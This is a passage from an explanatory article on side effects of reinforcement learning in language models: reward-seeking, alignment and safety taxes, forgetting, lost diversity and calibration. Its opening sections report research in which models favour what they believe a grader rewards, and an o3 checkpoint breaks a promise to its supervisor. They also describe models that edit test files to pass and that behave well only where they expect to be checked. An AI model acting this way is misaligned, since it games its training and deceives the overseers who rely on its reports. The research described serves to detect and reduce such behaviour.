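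Their main method uses two copies of the same model. They finetune the first on thousands of invented news articles, memos and style guides, in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The styles are trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither is better in itself. For a style $f$ and its opposite $\neg f$, the measure is

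$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader } f,\ \text{leadership } \neg f)-R(\text{grader } \neg f,\ \text{leadership } f)$$

where $R$ is the share of programs written in style $f$. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour.

The documents have to describe a grader and a user who want different things. In earlier trials, they described only one party's wishes, and models often inferred that the others wanted the same. A model that followed the grader's preferences might therefore only have been trying to please the user.

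The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a capabilities-focused RL run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other party was the leadership, the users or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

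The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the task. This time the documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, if the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, if the grader rewards honesty |
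|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the belief that finishing earns reward changed its behaviour little. The belief that honesty earns reward made it keep its promise. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators. Good behaviour of this kind depends on what the model believes about its grader, and may disappear if the model concludes that nobody is checking.

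Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to edit the test files in coding tasks. The average gap in one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned more than how to do that.

### An attempt on Olmo 3

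All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during a developer's RL comes from one run of one model, OpenAI's o3. OpenAI hasn't released the checkpoints, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, which has published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no growth in reward-seeking.

This could mean, as vigji concludes, that RLVR did not make Olmo a reward-seeker. It could also mean that the documents failed to change Olmo's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, so they warn that a null result on a new model is ambiguous. Their own check on models with known loyalties also had an exception, a model trained to please users that still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

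Differences in training are another possible cause. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which RL on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

A made-up example shows why the variety of training tasks could matter. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task for 1,000 updates, and each update multiplies the odds of a habit that helps on the current task by 1.01. A trick that works on only one kind of task is reinforced about ten times, which raises its odds by 10%. Thinking about what the grader will reward helps on every kind of task, so it is reinforced all 1,000 times, and its odds grow about 21,000-fold.

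If this is right, Olmo's RL may have been too short or too uniform for the effect to develop. Running the same test on several open models whose RL differed in length and variety would be more informative than another single comparison.

### Remedies

In the hint experiment, the trait disappeared when the researchers removed its advantage by making the hints no more accurate than guesses. Developers can do the same to an unwanted habit by adding training tasks where it lowers the reward, but they have to know about the habit first.

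Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the unwanted trait, though they haven't tested this. In the flattery example, a penalty of $\lambda$ for flattering answers changes the covariance from 0.10 to $0.10-0.25\lambda$. A penalty of 0.4 would hold flattery at 50%. The share of correct answers would then rise to 71% instead of 75%, because the penalty also falls on correct answers that flatter. The penalty only works on what the detector recognises. When Google accidentally penalised its model for openly discussing shortcuts, the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

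Anthropic's researchers tested three ways to reduce the wider misbehaviour that a model develops when it learns to cheat in training, and all three helped. The first was to prevent the cheating, and the second was to vary the safety training so that it covered more than chats. In the third, called inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to the wider misbehaviour.

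In the third result, the rewarded actions were the same with and without the statement, so cheating alone can't have produced the wider misbehaviour. The misbehaviour seems to have come from the model learning to act against what it understood people to want. When cheating is permitted, it no longer goes against those wishes, so rewarding it can't reinforce that tendency.

Inoculation has weaknesses. A model that cheats with permission still programs poorly. Højmark and colleagues call inoculation only a partial remedy because it can still lead to undesirable generalisation. They cite a 2026 study which found that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until something in the prompt triggers it.

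RL can also spread good traits, as OpenAI's training on beneficial behaviour showed, but safety training may work badly on a model that already seeks reward. Such a model can earn full reward by behaving well wherever it expects the grader to check, which leaves the training nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing checkpoints throughout RL. A sudden rise in the grader's influence could be a sign that the reward has begun to favour something developers didn't intend, though nobody has yet tried using this warning sign during a live training run.

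## What abilities does a model lose in the process?

Training can improve a model on the rewarded tasks and make it worse at others, even when the reward is accurate. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that RL on customers' prompts lowered InstructGPT's scores on standard tests of reading and translation. They called such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give people a reason to prefer unaligned models.

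### The alignment tax

The scores below are for the largest model, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RL | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Calculations from a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the remedy. During RL, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model to predict ordinary pretraining text, by adding a third term to the objective:

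$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of the pretraining text. Adding this text recovered most of the lost scores and hardly changed how much people liked the answers, but it doubled the training time.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value and used the original GPT-3 as the reference, but the scores did not fully recover and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on customers' prompts, while pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

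SFT was sometimes the main cause of the drop in performance. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 58.9 on SQuADv2, compared with 46.6 after SFT and 48.1 after RL, so SFT alone was enough to cause the whole drop. These comparisons are approximate, because RL started from separate SFT models that were trained for less time and partly on pretraining text.

### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

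In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, using either SFT or RL (GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty). They then tested the model on six unrelated benchmarks. Because the training settings affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of versions and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping older ones. With RL, the older skills stayed almost unchanged as the new one improved, whereas with SFT they declined, most steeply in the mathematics runs.

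The best predictor of forgetting that the researchers found for both methods was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task alone. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

The image experiment shows why the two methods end up in different places. A network had to label pictures of digits, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network originally answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Many different policies would now get full marks. For any policy $\pi$ that gives only correct answers,

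$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0^{\text{correct}})+\log\frac{1}{p}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $p$ its success rate, and $\pi_0^{\text{correct}}$ its distribution restricted to correct answers. The first term is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi_0^{\text{correct}}$, which here means answering "4" 75% of the time and "2" 25% of the time. The divergence is then $\log(1/0.8)\approx 0.22$. SFT on examples that label every even digit "2" would also produce a perfect score, but with a divergence of $\log 5\approx 1.61$.

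Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to the nearest successful policy. SFT goes wherever its examples lead. (The proof averages over the new policy's answers. The best predictor of forgetting averages over the original model's, though both versions predicted well in the image experiment.)

The formula also implies that some divergence from the original model is unavoidable. If the model originally succeeds 10% of the time, the nearest successful policy has a divergence of 2.3, and if it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the divergence is 6.9. A model should therefore lose more of its older skills when it learns a task it almost never succeeds at, though this prediction still needs testing.

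Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers calculated the nearest set of correct labels for the image task and used them for SFT, the network forgot even less than with RL. And in the chemistry task, they compared four methods:

| | Learns only from good answers | Also learns from bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current model | Forgets little | Forgets little (GRPO) |
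| Uses a fixed dataset | Forgets more (SFT) | Forgets more (SimPO) |

RL causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own answers. This contradicts Lai and colleagues (2025), who also found less forgetting with RL but attributed it to RL's use of wrong answers.

RL doesn't always preserve a model's abilities better than SFT does. The largest InstructGPT model lost more with RL, possibly because it was trained with a reward model, which can nearly always score some other answer higher and so keeps changing the model. A right-or-wrong reward stops doing so once every answer is correct. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a large divergence on one task damages skills on another, and they tested only fairly small models.

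### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Another possible explanation is that RL changes fewer of the network's parameters than SFT does. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared published models with the versions they started from. RL had left 36% to 92% of the parameters unchanged, while SFT had left only 0.6% to 19% unchanged.

Much of this difference comes from rounding. The models store their parameters in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next value above 1 is about 1.008, so a smaller change may disappear when the program saves the number. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the unchanged parameters began to change too. Shenfeld and colleagues trained with a more precise format and got equally good models in which RL had changed parameters throughout the network.

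The location of the larger changes is harder to dismiss, because it partly repeats across runs. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed parameters overlapped by about 58%, compared with about 43% expected by chance. They argue that the pretrained network steers RL towards certain regions and away from the directions in which its weights are largest, and that SFT changes those directions more.

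This may eventually help explain forgetting, but the size of the parameter changes predicts it poorly. In the image experiment, measures of that size explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. The published models also differ in how much training they had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

### The safety tax

Reasoning models seem to lose an especially large amount of ability when they learn to refuse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) finetuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a Qwen model, on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. One set of refusals had a short, fixed line of reasoning, and the other, from the SafeChain dataset, had long reasoning.

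| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model safe, but it lost more ability than it had gained from reasoning training. It may have learned to stop thinking early because the thinking ended early in every example.

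RL did not cause this loss. Huang and colleagues used SFT for the safety training, and the developers of s1.1 had used SFT for the reasoning training that made it less safe. Huang and colleagues describe their method as a simplified version of DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek used RL for both kinds of training. The results therefore show what 1,000 narrow examples can do to a model, but not how much ability it would have lost if the safety training had used RL.

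The source of the examples also matters. SafeChain's answers came from a DeepSeek model, and a related DeepSeek model finetuned on them lost only one point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Huang and colleagues suspect that familiar-looking examples do less damage, which fits the finding that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from where it started. But the safety gain was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer.

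Researchers have since tried to keep the safety gains without the loss of ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several approaches, including shortening the reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses SFT only as a warm-up, then picks prompts of moderate difficulty and runs RL with several automatically checked rewards. This design is meant to preserve general ability. *SAVeR²* defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it, so its measure includes any damage from the warm-up.

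RLHF can also make a model lose abilities, as happened with InstructGPT. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Lin and colleagues compared several remedies and got the best results from model merging, which combines the model's parameters from before and after training, though a slight loss remained.

### Fewer different answers

RL is meant to remove some variety. In the earlier example with good, middling and bad answers, the model trained with a small KL penalty gave the good answer almost every time, and losing the others did no harm.

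When several answers are good, RL can make a model give almost only one of them. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two fine poems, and the reward model scores them 1.00 and 0.95. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first becomes $e^{0.5}\approx 1.6$ times as likely as the second. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it becomes $e^{5}\approx 148$ times as likely, so a difference that may be noise in the reward model almost eliminates the second poem. If two good answers score equally but one starts out ten times rarer, it stays ten times rarer. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), cited in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), conclude in their title that RL with a KL penalty "Is Designed to Mode Collapse", meaning that it concentrates on a few kinds of answer.

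In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of diversity in a model's outputs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised finetuning. A third measure of diversity, how often the summaries contradicted each other, showed no real difference.

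RLHF also made summaries of different posts somewhat more alike. The reward model can't be the whole reason, because using it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries did not have this effect.

In return, the RLHF model beat the SFT model both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither had trained on, though both models' quality dropped by about the same amount on the news articles. In a separate test of following instructions, RLHF's advantage grew when the prompts contained several steps that built on one another. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety on instructions, but their measures of variety suit short texts better than long answers.

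When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, the model's summaries of each post became even more alike, and their quality fell. This contradicts the simple account above, in which a larger penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. The formula describes the ideal endpoint of training, which real training evidently did not reach.

In mathematics and programming, variety matters mainly because it lets a model solve more problems over many attempts. Chen and colleagues traced the loss of this ability to training too long on problems the model could already solve. In creative work, variety is useful only among good answers. Suppose one model writes 16 different story openings, of which four are good, and another writes 14 good ones of six different kinds. The second model is less varied but gives a writer more good openings to choose from. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality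 of LLM Generated Content* (2025) therefore measures variety and quality together.

The most direct remedy is to reward variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier red-teaming work that added measures of output diversity to the RL stage so that the test prompts covered more cases. Other attempts replaced the KL divergence with different measures of distance, which increased variety but somewhat reduced alignment. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also build variety into the RL stage.

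### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tested this on multiple-choice questions, using the probability the model gave to each option as its confidence. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration considerably worse.

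The report doesn't separate the stages of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) does so for a family of models based on Mistral-7B. The base model and the SFT version were fairly well calibrated, but the version trained with both SFT and DPO was not.

The training objectives explain the difference. The loss used in pretraining and SFT is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so it rewards calibration. RL and DPO reward the better answer. Suppose that on a certain type of question, option A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and the model starts with these probabilities. The expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2}\approx 7.4$, which raises its probability to 92% even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

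A model can also state its confidence in words, which is what most users see. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" earns 0. The reward also doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so claiming certainty doesn't lower it.

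### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer, and changed the reward to

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used to grade forecasts since 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

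If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals $p$, so accurate confidence gives the highest average score. The remaining term, $p^2$, is largest for the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.20.

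Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. A logarithmic score is also proper, but using it in place of the Brier score could still favor wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would receive $0.5-\log 2\approx -0.19$ on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would receive zero.

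Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some necessary paragraphs so that the model often had good reason for doubt. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: calibration error |
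|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibrated reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error equals the error rate in both settings (37% and 46%), as one would expect if the model's stated confidence were always near 100%. On HotpotQA, calibration improved only because the model was right more often. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse.

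The new reward reduced calibration error more than prompting the model to reflect did. Prompting the ordinary RL model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibrated reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. But that model's error on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

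In a second experiment, on mathematics, a short SFT stage on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty reduced the error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.25 to 0.18. But accuracy on those datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect the SFT made the model forget.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Developers can also correct confidence after training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model to rescale the trained model's confidence, without needing correct answers. With Gemma 3 12B as the pretrained model, this reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. Rescaling doesn't stop a model from guessing if it has learned to, because the answers stay the same.

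### Which losses come from reinforcement learning itself?

If developers ran RL without a KL penalty until the expected reward reached its maximum, the model would give only the highest-scoring answers. When the reward scores each answer separately, nothing in the objective preserves variety among good answers or keeps token probabilities calibrated. Maximising reward therefore reduces both, by an amount that depends on the KL penalty and the length of training. A reward that compares an answer with the model's other answers can encourage variety, because a varied set then scores higher.

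Whether reinforcement learning makes a model's stated confidence less accurate depends on the reward. The model states its confidence as part of its answer, so a developer can score it. When Damani and colleagues did this, training made stated confidence more accurate on unfamiliar questions instead of less.

SFT can cause forgetting too, as it did in the safety-tax experiments and probably in the 500-example warm-up. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on an RL model's answers preserved old skills as well as RL did. A developer who wants to limit forgetting should therefore focus more on where the training answers come from, and how far they move the model from its starting point, than on whether to use SFT or RL.
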